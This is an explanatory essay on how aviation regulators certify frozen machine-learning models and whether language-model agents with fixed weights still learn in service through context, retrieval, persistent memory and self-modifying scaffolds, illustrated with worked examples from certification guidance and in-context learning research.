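# Does an AI system with frozen weights still learn after certification? Context, retrieval, memory and self-modifying agents

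## How aviation approves a trained model, and what "frozen" means

In aviation, certification means that an authority checks an aircraft, or a piece of equipment on it, against safety rules before it enters service. For software, authorities have long expected engineers to write down what a program has to do and then show that each line of it serves one of those written purposes. This method does not fit a machine-learning model, because the model's behaviour depends on numbers (its weights) that are adjusted automatically using examples, not chosen by an engineer. So far, regulators check how the developer trained the model and approve the result on the condition that it stays as it is. A model whose weights do not change after approval is called *frozen*.

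The condition is easy to apply to a network that locates the runway in a camera image. It is much harder to apply to a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, when the model works as an agent that carries out tasks by itself. An agent's weights can stay fixed for its whole service life while its behaviour changes with what it reads in a session, the documents it looks up, the notes it keeps and the code around it. Whether these changes count as the learning that regulators exclude depends first on what the regulators check and why they want the model to stay fixed.

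### Development assurance, and where training breaks it

Aviation's established method for software is called development assurance. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes it as a set of processes that give confidence that a system performs its intended function and is free of unacceptable unintended behaviour. The rigour depends on how much harm a failure could do. Development assurance levels (DALs) run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would have no effect on safety.

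An aircraft might be required to sound a warning when it is low and its landing gear is still up. A designer splits this requirement into two smaller ones, one about the altitude reading and one about the gear switch. A programmer writes code that compares the two, and a tester writes a test for each requirement and records which lines of code the tests reach. An auditor can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, or trace a requirement to its code and test. Code that no test reaches is suspect, because either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and verification going back up on the right.

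Training a model breaks the V-shaped development process at its lowest point. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the problems in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, from the point of view of three manufacturers (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace). The intended behaviour comes from the training data instead of written "shall" statements. Humans can't interpret the weights of a deep network, so nobody can trace a given weight to a requirement. The coverage check is also almost useless to an auditor, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can therefore score 100%.

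A trained network still responds consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues stress, so it is not random. But we can no longer argue from the code to its purpose, so approval has to rest on some other argument.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement *learning assurance*. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise (perform well on inputs that were not in its training data) and be robust (keep performing well in all foreseeable conditions).

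An inspector cannot tell what a model has learned by looking inside it, and so checks the training data, the training process and the test results. This evidence is about a learning process, so it can only be complete once the learning has stopped, which is most of the argument for freezing the model.

EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which the developer supplies the correct answer with each example, only for components at DAL C or below. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, only at DAL D or below. Applicants also may not lower the assurance level of an item inside the machine-learning component, though designers of conventional systems can sometimes do this by adding other safeguards around an item.

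### The W-shaped process, with a runway detector

EASA adapts the V into a W with two valleys. In the first, the applicant (the company seeking approval) designs, trains and checks a model on ordinary computers. In the second, it builds that model into avionics and checks it again. Issue 2 includes a worked use case on visual landing guidance, developed with the company Daedalean. In the simplified variant used here, a camera in the nose of a small aeroplane sends pictures to a neural network, which marks the four corners of the runway in each one, and a display shows the pilot the result.

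The applicant begins with requirements, describing how crews will use the detector and the conditions in which the aircraft will fly with it, which EASA calls the operational domain. That description is too coarse for training a network, so the applicant refines it into an *operational design domain* (ODD), the declared conditions in which the AI component has to work and for which the applicant tests it. For the runway detector, these include distance, light and weather, as well as image properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. The ranges can depend on one another. For example, the network might have to find the runway from five kilometres away in clear air but only from two in haze. The ODD may be narrower than the conditions in which the aeroplane flies. If it excludes heavy rain, for example, the pilot lands in heavy rain without the detector's help. Occasionally a range is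 wider than the operational one, because training on conditions beyond the operational limits improves performance within them.

In case these boundaries fail, the component must be able to monitor whether it is still inside its ODD, detect inputs unlike anything in its data, and record what happened for later investigation.

The ODD matters more here than operating limits do for ordinary equipment. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's newest draft, EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can show which rule produced an output, but the applicant can show that the output arose in conditions covered by its tests of the network.

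Data management comes next. The applicant collects pictures of approaches, has people mark the runway corners in them, and divides the pictures into three independent sets for training, comparing candidate models (the validation set) and final testing. EASA wants the applicant to set quality requirements for the data, including where each picture came from, how accurate the labels are, whether anything could have corrupted the files, and whether the collection represents the whole ODD. A thousand pictures of sunny approaches to one airport would fail that last requirement. The sets need to be independent because if the same runway appears in both the training and test sets, the network may score well by having memorised it. EASA may tolerate some overlap in low-criticality applications.

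Next, in learning process management, the applicant selects the type of network, the performance measures, and the software and hardware for training. If the applicant wants to rely on the training environment as evidence, it must qualify that environment too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and mainly on the finished model, which is static and under configuration control.

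Training is an optimisation. The network is a function *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is a picture and *w* is the set of all the weights. A cost function measures how far the corners predicted by the network are from the labelled ones, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts *w* to reduce the average cost. The applicant compares candidate models on the validation set, returns to the data or the design where results are poor, and eventually settles on one set of weights. This part of the W is highly iterative, and gaps in the data often show up only at this stage.

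The applicant next verifies the trained model on the test pictures, and EASA asks for quantified bounds on generalisation. For example, suppose the applicant has *n* independent test pictures, drawn from the same conditions the aircraft will meet, and measures the share in which the network misses the runway. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share differs from the true miss rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). With 10,000 pictures, the two are within 1.4 percentage points of each other with at least 95% confidence.

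The result depends on assumptions that the applicant has to justify. The test samples must be independent, and ten thousand successive frames of one approach are far from independent. The test conditions must match the flying conditions, which requires a good ODD. And *f* must be a single fixed function, chosen without looking at the test set. If the weights change afterwards, the inequality still holds for the old network, but it doesn't cover the new one in the aeroplane.

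An average miss rate is also not enough on its own. The applicant separately tests robustness, which includes how a little noise in the picture affects the corners the network finds and how well the network performs in rare but foreseeable cases.

The applicant next converts the trained model into an *inference model*, the version that runs in flight. This is necessary because developers train on powerful machines, in programming languages that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, while the aircraft's computer has far less capacity. The conversion might, for example, round the weights to fewer digits, which could move the predicted position of a runway corner by a pixel. EASA expects the applicant to document every such transformation and show that none degrades the model's behaviour.

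The applicant then repeats the checks on the inference model, the version that will fly. Finally, the applicant integrates the model with the conventional software that prepares its camera picture and turns the corners it outputs into a display, and verifies the whole system against the requirements from the start of the W. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that only a check in the assembled system can confirm that the implemented model is faithful to the trained one, because the separate pieces of hardware and software can't show this.

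The process ends with one set of weights, a record of the data and training run that produced it, and test results that apply only to that set.

### What the freeze covers

EASA's guidance (Issue 2, section C.1) covers "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval". It does not cover online learning, which continues while the system is in service.

An online version of the runway detector might compare the runway corners it detects with the aircraft's satellite position after every landing and correct its weights. It could well improve, but after a few hundred landings each aeroplane in the fleet would carry a different network, none of them the one that passed the tests. The network on an aeroplane based at a desert airfield might have become worse at detecting runways in snow without anyone knowing.

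The industry's draft standard also excludes models that keep learning in service. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, is drafting ED-324/ARP6983, which would give manufacturers a common way to develop machine-learning components. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's briefing to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), limits the scope of the first issue to "non-adaptive" machine learning in supervised mode, up to DAL C. The committee presents the restriction to offline learning as a safeguard that limits risk by preventing online learning. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which leaves no room for a model that changes after approval. The FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI and will begin with learned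 AI.

A frozen network can still perform worse over time because the conditions it operates in change. Airports repaint their markings and install new lights, and images that were typical during training become rare. EASA calls this model drift and wants developers to look for it in recorded data. They may then train a better version offline and submit it as a change.

The sentence in section C.1 refers to "the model" and does not mention the system around it, which hardly matters for a runway detector. EASA divides an AI-based system into the item that contains the model and "traditional" items that do not, and conventional development assurance covers the traditional items. So the weights are frozen, and everything else is ordinary software that the applicant has already traced, tested and put under configuration control. The same image produces the same runway corners this year and next.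 (A detector that follows the runway from one frame to the next does retain some information, but its designers decided exactly what, and that information is not needed after landing.) If the weights of such a system do not change, neither does the way it responds, so whoever drafted the limit had little reason to specify one rather than the other.

### Where the texts stand at the end of 2026

A concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive or detailed guidance. But until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has already done this with applications from several manufacturers and suppliers.

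The binding rules are to come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment (a draft rule open to public comment) that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still listed the proposal as awaiting its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

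In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article about the NPA, EASA states that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". It says that learning is to take place offline and that new versions of a model are to be introduced through controlled and documented changes. This is stricter than Issue 2 of the concept paper, which leaves online learning outside its guidance, so an applicant who wanted to use it would have no agreed way to make the case. However, the statement is EASA's summary for a magazine, not the legal wording, and the proposal can still change.

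In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment, with a deadline of 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error for rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. A model trained by reinforcement learning can still be frozen, since the trial and error can happen in a simulator and finish before approval.

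If mefby's summary is correct, this draft also covers language models. It opens a cautious route for off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. EASA does not think artificial general intelligence can be certified at present. Neither EASA's announcement nor the blog post mentions frozen models or online learning. They also give no guidance on the case that matters most here, a language model in a certified system that keeps records between sessions.

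ED-324/ARP6983 is late. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee told the FAA it was aiming for June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

These texts were written with modest, specific applications in mind. The use cases in Issue 2 include suggesting a radio frequency to the pilot, predicting climb and descent rates, and finding damage in X-ray images. The American pathfinder project that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace, at DAL D, that recommends a cruise altitude the pilot is free to ignore. Issue 2 mentions language models only as a topic for later issues. None of the texts was written for general-purpose frontier models, which millions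 of people use for any task they like. No such model has an ODD in EASA's sense, and its developers do not claim to have tested it against one. Asking whether an agent built on such a model is "frozen" therefore takes the term out of the setting where it had a clear meaning. The question is still useful, because the reason for the freeze, that test results apply only to the system tested, is not specific to aviation.

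### The parts of a language-model agent

The Air Current defines an agent as a software system that uses AI to perform tasks autonomously in response to predetermined goals. Suppose an airline has an agent at its maintenance desk, and a technician asks it whether a worn tyre may stay on for another day's flying.

The language model's *weights* are the product of training, like those of the runway detector, and the airline can freeze them in the same way. To produce an output, the model also needs an input, called its *context*, which is all the text and other material it can read at that point. The context holds the operator's standing instructions, the technician's question and the conversation so far. The model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and each piece joins the context before the model produces the next one, so the input changes even within a single reply.

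The weights probably don't contain the tyre limits, or not in a form anyone should trust. The agent therefore uses *retrieval*, which means it searches an external store, here the airline's maintenance manuals, and places the relevant page in the context. When the manufacturer revises that page, the agent answers differently the next morning, with no change to the model.

A context normally lasts no longer than the session. To keep information for later sessions, the agent needs *persistent memory*, records it writes in one session and reads in later ones. For example, the agent might note that this aircraft wears out its left tyres unusually fast, and the note would affect its answer to another technician a month later.

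The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools, code and control flow that turn a model into an agent. It assembles the context, sends it to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply calls for (a search, a calculation, an entry in the logbook), adds the result to the context and repeats these steps until the task is done. In most agents, people write the scaffold and the agent doesn't change it. An agent with permission to edit files can also rewrite its own tools or instructions, which makes its scaffold self-modifying.

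In the earlier notation, the agent's model computes *f*(*c*; *w*), with the context *c* in place of the picture *x*. Freezing *w* fixes the function, as it did for the runway detector. But the detector's input came from a camera, within a range of conditions the applicant had declared in advance. The agent's input can include documents that someone replaced yesterday, notes the agent wrote last month and instructions it has revised. These can still change after the model is frozen, as can the rest of the system's *writable state*, which is everything outside the weights that the system can change and that later affects its behaviour.

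## What counts as learning after approval

The maintenance agent may answer a question about a worn tyre differently in May than in April because it made a note in between. Whether this is learning depends on the definition, and aviation has no single one. EASA's wording is mostly about a model's parameters, while the FAA's is about whether an algorithm adapts in service. Many computer scientists look only at whether performance improves. All three definitions lead to the same conclusion about the frozen runway detector, but not about systems that keep information from one moment to the next, including some that aircraft have carried for decades.

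### The weights test

Under the weights test, a system learns in service only if the numbers set by training keep changing. EASA's definition of online learning in the glossary of Issue 2 is similar. It describes learning in which the system collects data in service and the model's parameters keep changing in response. EASA defines a model as a function whose parameters are determined by training, so for a neural network the parameters are essentially the weights.

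Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA's rules. They call a model static if its parameter values and architecture stay the same after offline training and throughout its service, and add that a static model "does not continue to learn in use".

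That inference is sound for the feedforward networks they mainly discuss, in which information flows only from input to output and nothing is kept for the next input. It is less safe for recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back in and so carry information from one input to the next. EASA's glossary lists recurrent networks as a common type, but its definition of online learning does not account for them.

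The vocabulary is also unsettled. Agogino and colleagues use "online learning" for training in which the examples arrive one after another, which could happen entirely in a laboratory. The FAA avoids the term because readers might think of the Internet. SAE International and EUROCAE treat "non-adaptive" and "offline" learning as the same thing, but EASA distinguishes them in its glossary. It defines adaptivity as a system's ability to change its feedback process so as to keep performing well after a failure or a change in the environment, and warns readers not to confuse this with learning during operations.

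An advantage of the weights test is that anyone can apply it without judging the system's behaviour. An inspector computes a checksum of the weights file at approval and later compares it with the checksum of the file in the aircraft. A checksum is a short number that almost certainly changes if any digit in the file does.

### The adaptation test

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, instead distinguishes algorithms under the direct control of their designer ("learned AI") from those that adapt in the operational environment ("learning AI"). The manufacturer of a learned system can assure its safety during design. If the manufacturer later retrains the system on data collected in service, the new version has to go through assurance again, and the time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can issue updates.

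This approach fails for learning AI because, in the FAA's words, "it is not possible to qualify each version". If 200 aircraft each made four landings a day, the detector that corrects its weights after every landing would produce 800 new versions daily, and nobody could test each one before the aircraft's next approach. The FAA therefore wants assurance to cover the learning itself, either as part of the learning process or through safeguards in the operating environment. It also thinks learning systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring of performance or recurrent certification.

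The FAA worries that a system may adapt in a way that makes it worse, or learn something that is inaccurate or does not generalise. The agency treats learning systems as a research topic for now, although its list of possible uses includes maintenance software that improves when allowed to learn over time.

This reasoning applies to any change that leaves an aircraft operating an untested version of the system, whether or not the weights change. The adaptation test is therefore broader than the weights test and closer to the purpose of approval. But it is harder to apply, because a designer can specify exactly how a system will adapt, so the same system can be "under the direct control of the designer" and also one that "adapts in operation".

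### The performance test

The definition of learning that computer scientists quote most often comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). Under this definition, a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, according to some measure, improves with that experience, regardless of how the improvement happens.

To apply the definition, we have to name the task, the measure and the experience, and whether the agent counts as having learned can depend on which we choose. Suppose the maintenance agent's task is answering questions about one aircraft, the measure is the share of correct answers, and the experience is last month's sessions. If the agent's notes from those sessions raise that share, it has learned. The same notes may make no difference if the task is answering questions about a type of aircraft it has never dealt with.

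Mitchell's definition has a gap as a test for regulators because it counts only improvement as learning. A self-correcting detector that gets worse at finding snowy runways hasn't learned anything about that task by this definition, yet that is the kind of outcome that worries the FAA. Replacing "improves" with "changes" would not work, because a scratched camera lens also changes the detector's performance without any learning.

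EASA's glossary entry for machine learning as a whole is closer to Mitchell. It refers to algorithms that let computers "evolve behaviours based on observing data". A system that did this in service without changing its parameters would fit that entry but not the entry for online learning.

### A formula for the whole system

A little notation makes the disagreement easier to locate. We can write the system's output as

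y = F(w, m, x),

where *w* is the weights, *x* is the current input and *m* is the writable state, meaning whatever the system has kept from earlier. After each output the state changes according to

m′ = U(m, x, y).

For the maintenance agent, *x* is the technician's question, *m* includes the agent's notes, and *U* includes the step in which the agent writes a new note. *U* cannot alter *w*, so the weights are frozen. The simplest form of the runway detector has no *m*.

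Each value of *m* gives the system one function from inputs to outputs. Approving *w* therefore approves a function for every value *m* can take, and it matters a great deal how those values affect the outputs.

Sometimes *m* plays no part. The agent gives different answers about two tyres because *x* is different, and this is merely a *response to input*. In other systems *m* is a *state estimate*, a running guess at some quantity in the world, such as altitude. The designer fixed which quantity *m* represents. New measurements gradually displace old ones, so the starting estimate eventually hardly matters.

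*Adaptation within fixed limits* goes further because *m* alters how the system responds, for instance how far it moves a control surface to correct a given error. *U* can change *m* only within a range that the designer declared and tested. In *open-ended learning that persists*, *m* also alters the response, but nobody has declared a testable range, and the changes survive a restart. These cases have no sharp boundaries, and a single system can contain several of them.

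Whether an applicant can realistically test every value of *m* depends on how many there are. For one fixed detector and 10,000 test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 1.4 percentage points. Suppose the detector has a state with *K* possible values, and the applicant runs the same *n* pictures through it for each value. The probability that any of the *K* measured rates is off by more than ε is at most 2*K*·exp(−2*n*ε²). For 1,000 values, the margin grows only to 2.3 points, but the applicant needs ten million runs. A memory of 125 bytes, about enough for one sentence, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The margin would be about 19 points, and no computer could complete the runs.

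This calculation quantifies the FAA's remark about qualifying each version, but it is pessimistic because most of those values would never occur and many would have the same effect. An applicant who could sort the values into a few groups and show that the system behaves alike within each would need far fewer tests. This may be feasible for a handful of control settings, but there is no agreed way to do it for sentences in ordinary language.

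### Filters, controllers and databases

Conventional avionics already contain systems whose behaviour depends on more than the current input. A Kalman filter estimates a quantity from a series of noisy measurements. Suppose an aircraft is flying level, the filter's estimate of its altitude is 1,000 feet, and the altimeter reads 1,020. If the estimate and the reading are equally uncertain, the filter moves its estimate halfway, to 1,010. The new estimate is less uncertain, so the filter moves it only a third of the way towards the next reading, and a quarter of the way towards the one after. In the standard linear filter, these fractions depend on the noise levels that an engineer entered, not on the readings, so the engineer can calculate all of them before take-off.

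A Kalman filter has no trained weights, and its designer controls every step, so it isn't learning under the weights test or the adaptation test. It passes Mitchell's test if the task is to estimate altitude on the current flight, because the estimate improves with each reading. It fails that test if the task is to estimate altitude on later flights, because those estimates don't improve.

An adaptive flight controller is a harder case. Suppose a controller commands an elevator movement of *r*/*b* to achieve a desired pitch rate *r*, where *b* is its estimate of the elevator's effectiveness, normally 1. If damage halves that effectiveness, the aircraft at first pitches at half the desired rate. The controller detects the shortfall and lowers *b* to 0.5, which doubles its commands and restores the response. The designer has limited *b* to values between 0.4 and 1.2, so if damage reduced the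 effectiveness to 0.3, *b* would stop at 0.4 and the aircraft would reach only 75% of the desired rate.

This controller's performance clearly improves with experience. It has no trained model, and EASA's glossary would put its behaviour under the adaptivity of the system and not under online learning. The FAA's wording points both ways, since the controller adapts in operation but follows a rule, and stays within limits, that its designer chose. (The FAA's categories are also meant for AI, which a conventional controller may not be.)

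The FAA's reason for the distinction settles the question better than the wording does. Tests can cover the range from 0.4 to 1.2 in small steps, which in effect qualifies every version, as long as the aircraft behaves smoothly between steps and while the estimate is changing.

An updated navigation database changes behaviour more visibly than either. Airlines load a new edition every 28 days, and the same flight computer may then follow a different route to the same runway. But this isn't learning under any of the tests, because no weights change, people prepare and load the data, and the computer's experience plays no part. In the formula, the database is part of *x*, a slowly changing input, because *U* cannot write to it. A wrong runway coordinate is still dangerous, which is why authorities control these databases separately.

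### A network that learns with fixed weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network that learns while its weights stay fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights over many randomly generated problems. At each step the network receives its last action, the resulting reward and the new observation, and it keeps its internal activity, or hidden state, from one attempt at a problem to the next. Training maximises the total reward over all the attempts, which favours weights that make the network work out what kind of problem it faces and then exploit the answer. This faster learning happens within each problem, in the hidden state, which the researchers clear before the next problem. Jane Wang and colleagues described a closely related method the same year in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*.

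The simplest problem is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose there are two machines, and A pays a coin on 30% of plays while B pays on 70%. A player who chooses at random wins about 50 coins in 100 plays. A simple learner could instead count its wins and losses on each machine, play each five times, and from then on choose the machine with the higher value of (wins + 1)/(plays + 2). If A pays twice in its first five plays and B three times, the estimates are 3/7 (43%) for A and 4/7 (57%) for B, so the learner continues with B. If B pays 66 times in its 95 plays in total, the learner finishes with 68 coins.

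The four counts are *m*, adding to them is *U*, and the rule for choosing is *F*. Only the counts change between the first play and the hundredth, while the rule stays the same. Duan and colleagues did not build any counts into their network, so training had to produce something in the hidden state that serves the same purpose.

The network was tested on 1,000 sets of five machines, with payout rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. It won an average of 78.7 coins in 100 plays on each set. Random choice won 49.9, and the Gittins index, a method mathematicians devised for this kind of problem, won 78.3. A player who knew the best machine from the start would average 83.3, since the highest of five such rates is 5/6 on average.

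On the hardest version, with 50 machines and 500 plays, the network won 438.9 coins and the Gittins index won 463.7. But when Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index. The shortfall therefore came from the slow process, not from a limit on what a network with fixed weights can learn.

Under the weights test, this network does not learn in service. EASA defines reinforcement learning as a process that updates the model's parameters, so the fast process wouldn't count as reinforcement learning either, though it consists of trial, error and reward. (EASA may revise this in Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning.) The network does learn under the adaptation test, since Duan and colleagues write that the agent can "adapt to the task at hand when deployed", and no designer wrote the rule it adapts by. It also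 plainly passes the performance test.

| System | What changes in service | Weights test | Adaptation test | Performance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Estimate of a physical quantity | Not learning | Not learning | Learning, within one flight |
| Adaptive flight controller | Control settings, within limits | Not learning | Unclear from the wording; not learning if tests cover the whole range | Learning |
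| Updated navigation database | Data that people load | Not learning | Not learning | Not learning |
| Recurrent network with fixed weights | Hidden state | Not learning | Learning | Learning, until someone clears the state |

The network has to learn from experience that B is the better machine today. Its weights cannot contain that fact, because the payout rates were not settled until after training. The objection that the network did all its learning in training and now only recognises which familiar problem it faces is partly right, since training determines what the network is able to pick up. For example, training on machines with constant payouts does not prepare a network for payouts that change halfway through.

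The objection is weaker still if the network's computation matches a known learning algorithm. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They showed that, with suitable fixed weights, it can carry out the updates of standard reinforcement-learning methods on data in its input. They also proved that training reaches such weights if it starts close enough to them and the training problems are varied enough. Their experiments used small, randomly generated problems, so they do not establish that a large language model works this way.

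Clearing the hidden state helps a lot to keep this kind of learning harmless. If the casino swaps the two payout rates overnight, a learner that starts the second day with empty counts can expect about 68 coins again. One that kept its counts starts with an estimate of 69% for B and 43% for A. B now pays only 30% of the time, but the learner would need about 200 more plays of B before its estimate for B fell below its estimate for A. It therefore plays B all 100 times on the second day and wins about 30 coins, fewer than it would by choosing at random. The two learners have the same weights and rule, and differ only in whether the program clears *m* overnight.

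### Moving the last layer into a data file

Another problem with the weights test is that someone has to decide what counts as a weight. The last layer of a neural network typically multiplies the numbers it receives, *h*, by a matrix *L*. Suppose the manufacturer of the runway detector keeps the other layers in the weights file but stores *L* in a data file, next to the display settings. The program loads both files and produces the same outputs as before.

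Now suppose the program may edit the data file and corrects *L* slightly after each landing. This is the kind of online learning that EASA's guidance does not cover, but an inspector who compares checksums of the weights file will find the same checksum on every aircraft in the fleet.

EASA's definition is better than that inspector's check because it counts the values in *L* as parameters wherever the manufacturer stores them, since training determined them. But the manufacturer could leave *L* alone and add a second matrix, *C*, which is all zeros at approval, so that the last layer computes (*L* + *C*)*h*. If the program then edits only *C*, no number that came from training changes, yet the detector behaves exactly as it did when the program edited *L*. To cover this case, the definition of a parameter would have to include any number that has the same role in the computation as a trained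 value.

Even the second matrix is unnecessary. Suppose that after landing *i* the program adds η·*e*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ to *C*, where *h*ᵢ is what the last layer received, *e*ᵢ is the error in its output and η is a small constant. After *n* landings, the correction for a new picture is

*Ch* = η Σ *e*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ · *h*).

The right-hand side uses only a list of past cases with their errors and a measure of how similar each case is to the new picture, so it needs no matrix. For example, suppose η = 0.1 and there is one past case, with *h*₁ = (1, 2) and an error of 3 pixels. For a new picture with *h* = (2, 1), the similarity is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the correction is 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2 pixels. The matrix version has *C* = (0.3, 0.6) and gives the same correction.

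A detector that edits a matrix and a detector that consults its records can therefore behave identically on every picture. A rule about parameters would prohibit the first design and might well permit the second. Under the adaptation test both are learning AI, because each aircraft ends up with a version that nobody has tested. In practice, the list of records grows with every landing, but an inspector can read it and delete a bad record, which is much harder once the program has added that record into a matrix.

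## In-context learning: how behaviour changes within one session

A runway detector that looks up past cases in a list can give exactly the same outputs as one that edits a matrix. A language model's context can serve as such a list. If a user adds a few solved examples of a task to the context, the model often does better on the next item, although its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and Tom Brown and colleagues made it widely known in 2020 with the model GPT-3.

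*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates in-context learning with a prompt that pairs "sea" with "la mer", "oysters" with "huitre" and "window" with "la fenetre", and ends with "cheese". A capable model continues with "fromage". The prompt never mentions French, so the model has to infer the task from the examples, but it learned the French for cheese in training. By contrast, an airline might have a private set of codes for cabin defects that appears in no training text. If a technician pastes fifty coded reports into a session and asks the maintenance agent to code the next one, the agent can only get the codes from those reports.

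### Attention as a step of gradient descent

In a transformer, text in one part of the context affects the output elsewhere through *attention*. For each piece of text, the model computes a key, which is used for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To write the next piece, the model computes a query, compares it with all the keys, and adds up the values, counting those with better-matching keys more heavily. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are weights, so a freeze fixes them, but the queries, keys and values depend on the context and disappear with it.

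Training normally adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single attention layer can produce the result of such a step from examples in its context.

Suppose the context holds two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the question 3. In both examples the second number is twice the first. An ordinary learner would fit a line *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0, and measure its error by half the mean squared difference:

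L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N = 2 is the number of examples. The slope of this loss at *w* = 0 is

(1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ = ½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = −5.

With a step size of 0.4, the learner moves *w* by 0.4 × 5 = 2. Its prediction for 3 goes from 0 to 6.

Attention can reach the same 6 without storing a *w* anywhere. Multiplying the step by the question and rearranging gives

(0.4/2) × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

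Here 3 is the query, the inputs 1 and 2 are the keys, and the outputs 2 and 4 are the values. The products 1 × 3 and 2 × 3 measure how well each key matches the query. The factor 0.2 comes from the frozen weights. No stored number changes between the prediction of 0 and the prediction of 6. The sum has the same form as the one that let the runway detector correct itself from its records.

The answer is exactly right because 0.4 is the best step size for inputs of this size. If the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, one step would take *w* to 8 and the prediction for 3 to 24. A frozen learning procedure therefore works only within its own range of conditions, which is separate from the range of any one task.

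Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training leads a network to perform gradient descent on the examples in its input. They trained one attention layer on random problems, each with its own linear rule and ten examples with ten-number inputs. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions almost coincided with those of one step of gradient descent at the best step size. A simple rescaling turned the trained weights into the ones they had worked out by hand to perform that step. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together. Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and their behaviour closely matched a variant that also transforms the input data at each step.

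These networks were small and the problems simple. The exact construction also leaves out softmax, which standard transformers use to turn the matches into positive shares that add up to one. When the researchers put softmax back, the agreement was weaker. They expected gradient descent to be one of several mechanisms behind in-context learning.

*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, by Hill and colleagues, disputes even the result for regression. Least squares finds the line with the smallest squared error, and on noiseless data it is exact whatever the size of the inputs. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which reviews this dispute in an appendix, Hill and colleagues' transformers stopped generalising when the distribution of prompts shifted, in a way that reflected the training data. The review describes the theory as unsettled even for the kinds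 of function on which in-context learning reportedly succeeds. This matters for assurance because an engineer could analyse a known algorithm much as one analyses an adaptive controller, but could not do the same for a partly memorised imitation of that algorithm.

### Rewriting the context as a change to the weights

Another result needs no assumption about which algorithm the network runs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at one block of a transformer, in which an attention layer passes its output to an ordinary network that begins by multiplying it by a matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for the question alone and *a*′ the output for the question with its context. They ask whether someone could delete the context and alter *W* instead, so that the rest of the block received exactly the same numbers. The altered matrix has to satisfy (*W*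 + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. The smallest change that does so, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|².

We can check this by multiplying both sides by *a*. Since *a*ᵀ*a* = |*a*|², the right-hand side becomes *W*(*a*′ − *a*), which is exactly the difference the context made. The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

In two dimensions, let *W* be the identity matrix, *a* = (1, 0) and *a*′ = (1, 1), so the context adds (0, 1). The formula gives a Δ*W* with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the altered matrix *W* + Δ*W* has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the altered matrix by *a* gives (1, 1), which is also what the original matrix gives for *a*′, when the context is present.

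Most real blocks also have a skip connection that passes their input around these layers, which requires a second change, to a constant that the block adds at the end. Dherin and colleagues made both changes in every block of a ten-layer transformer and found that the outputs with altered weights matched those with the context to about one part in a million.

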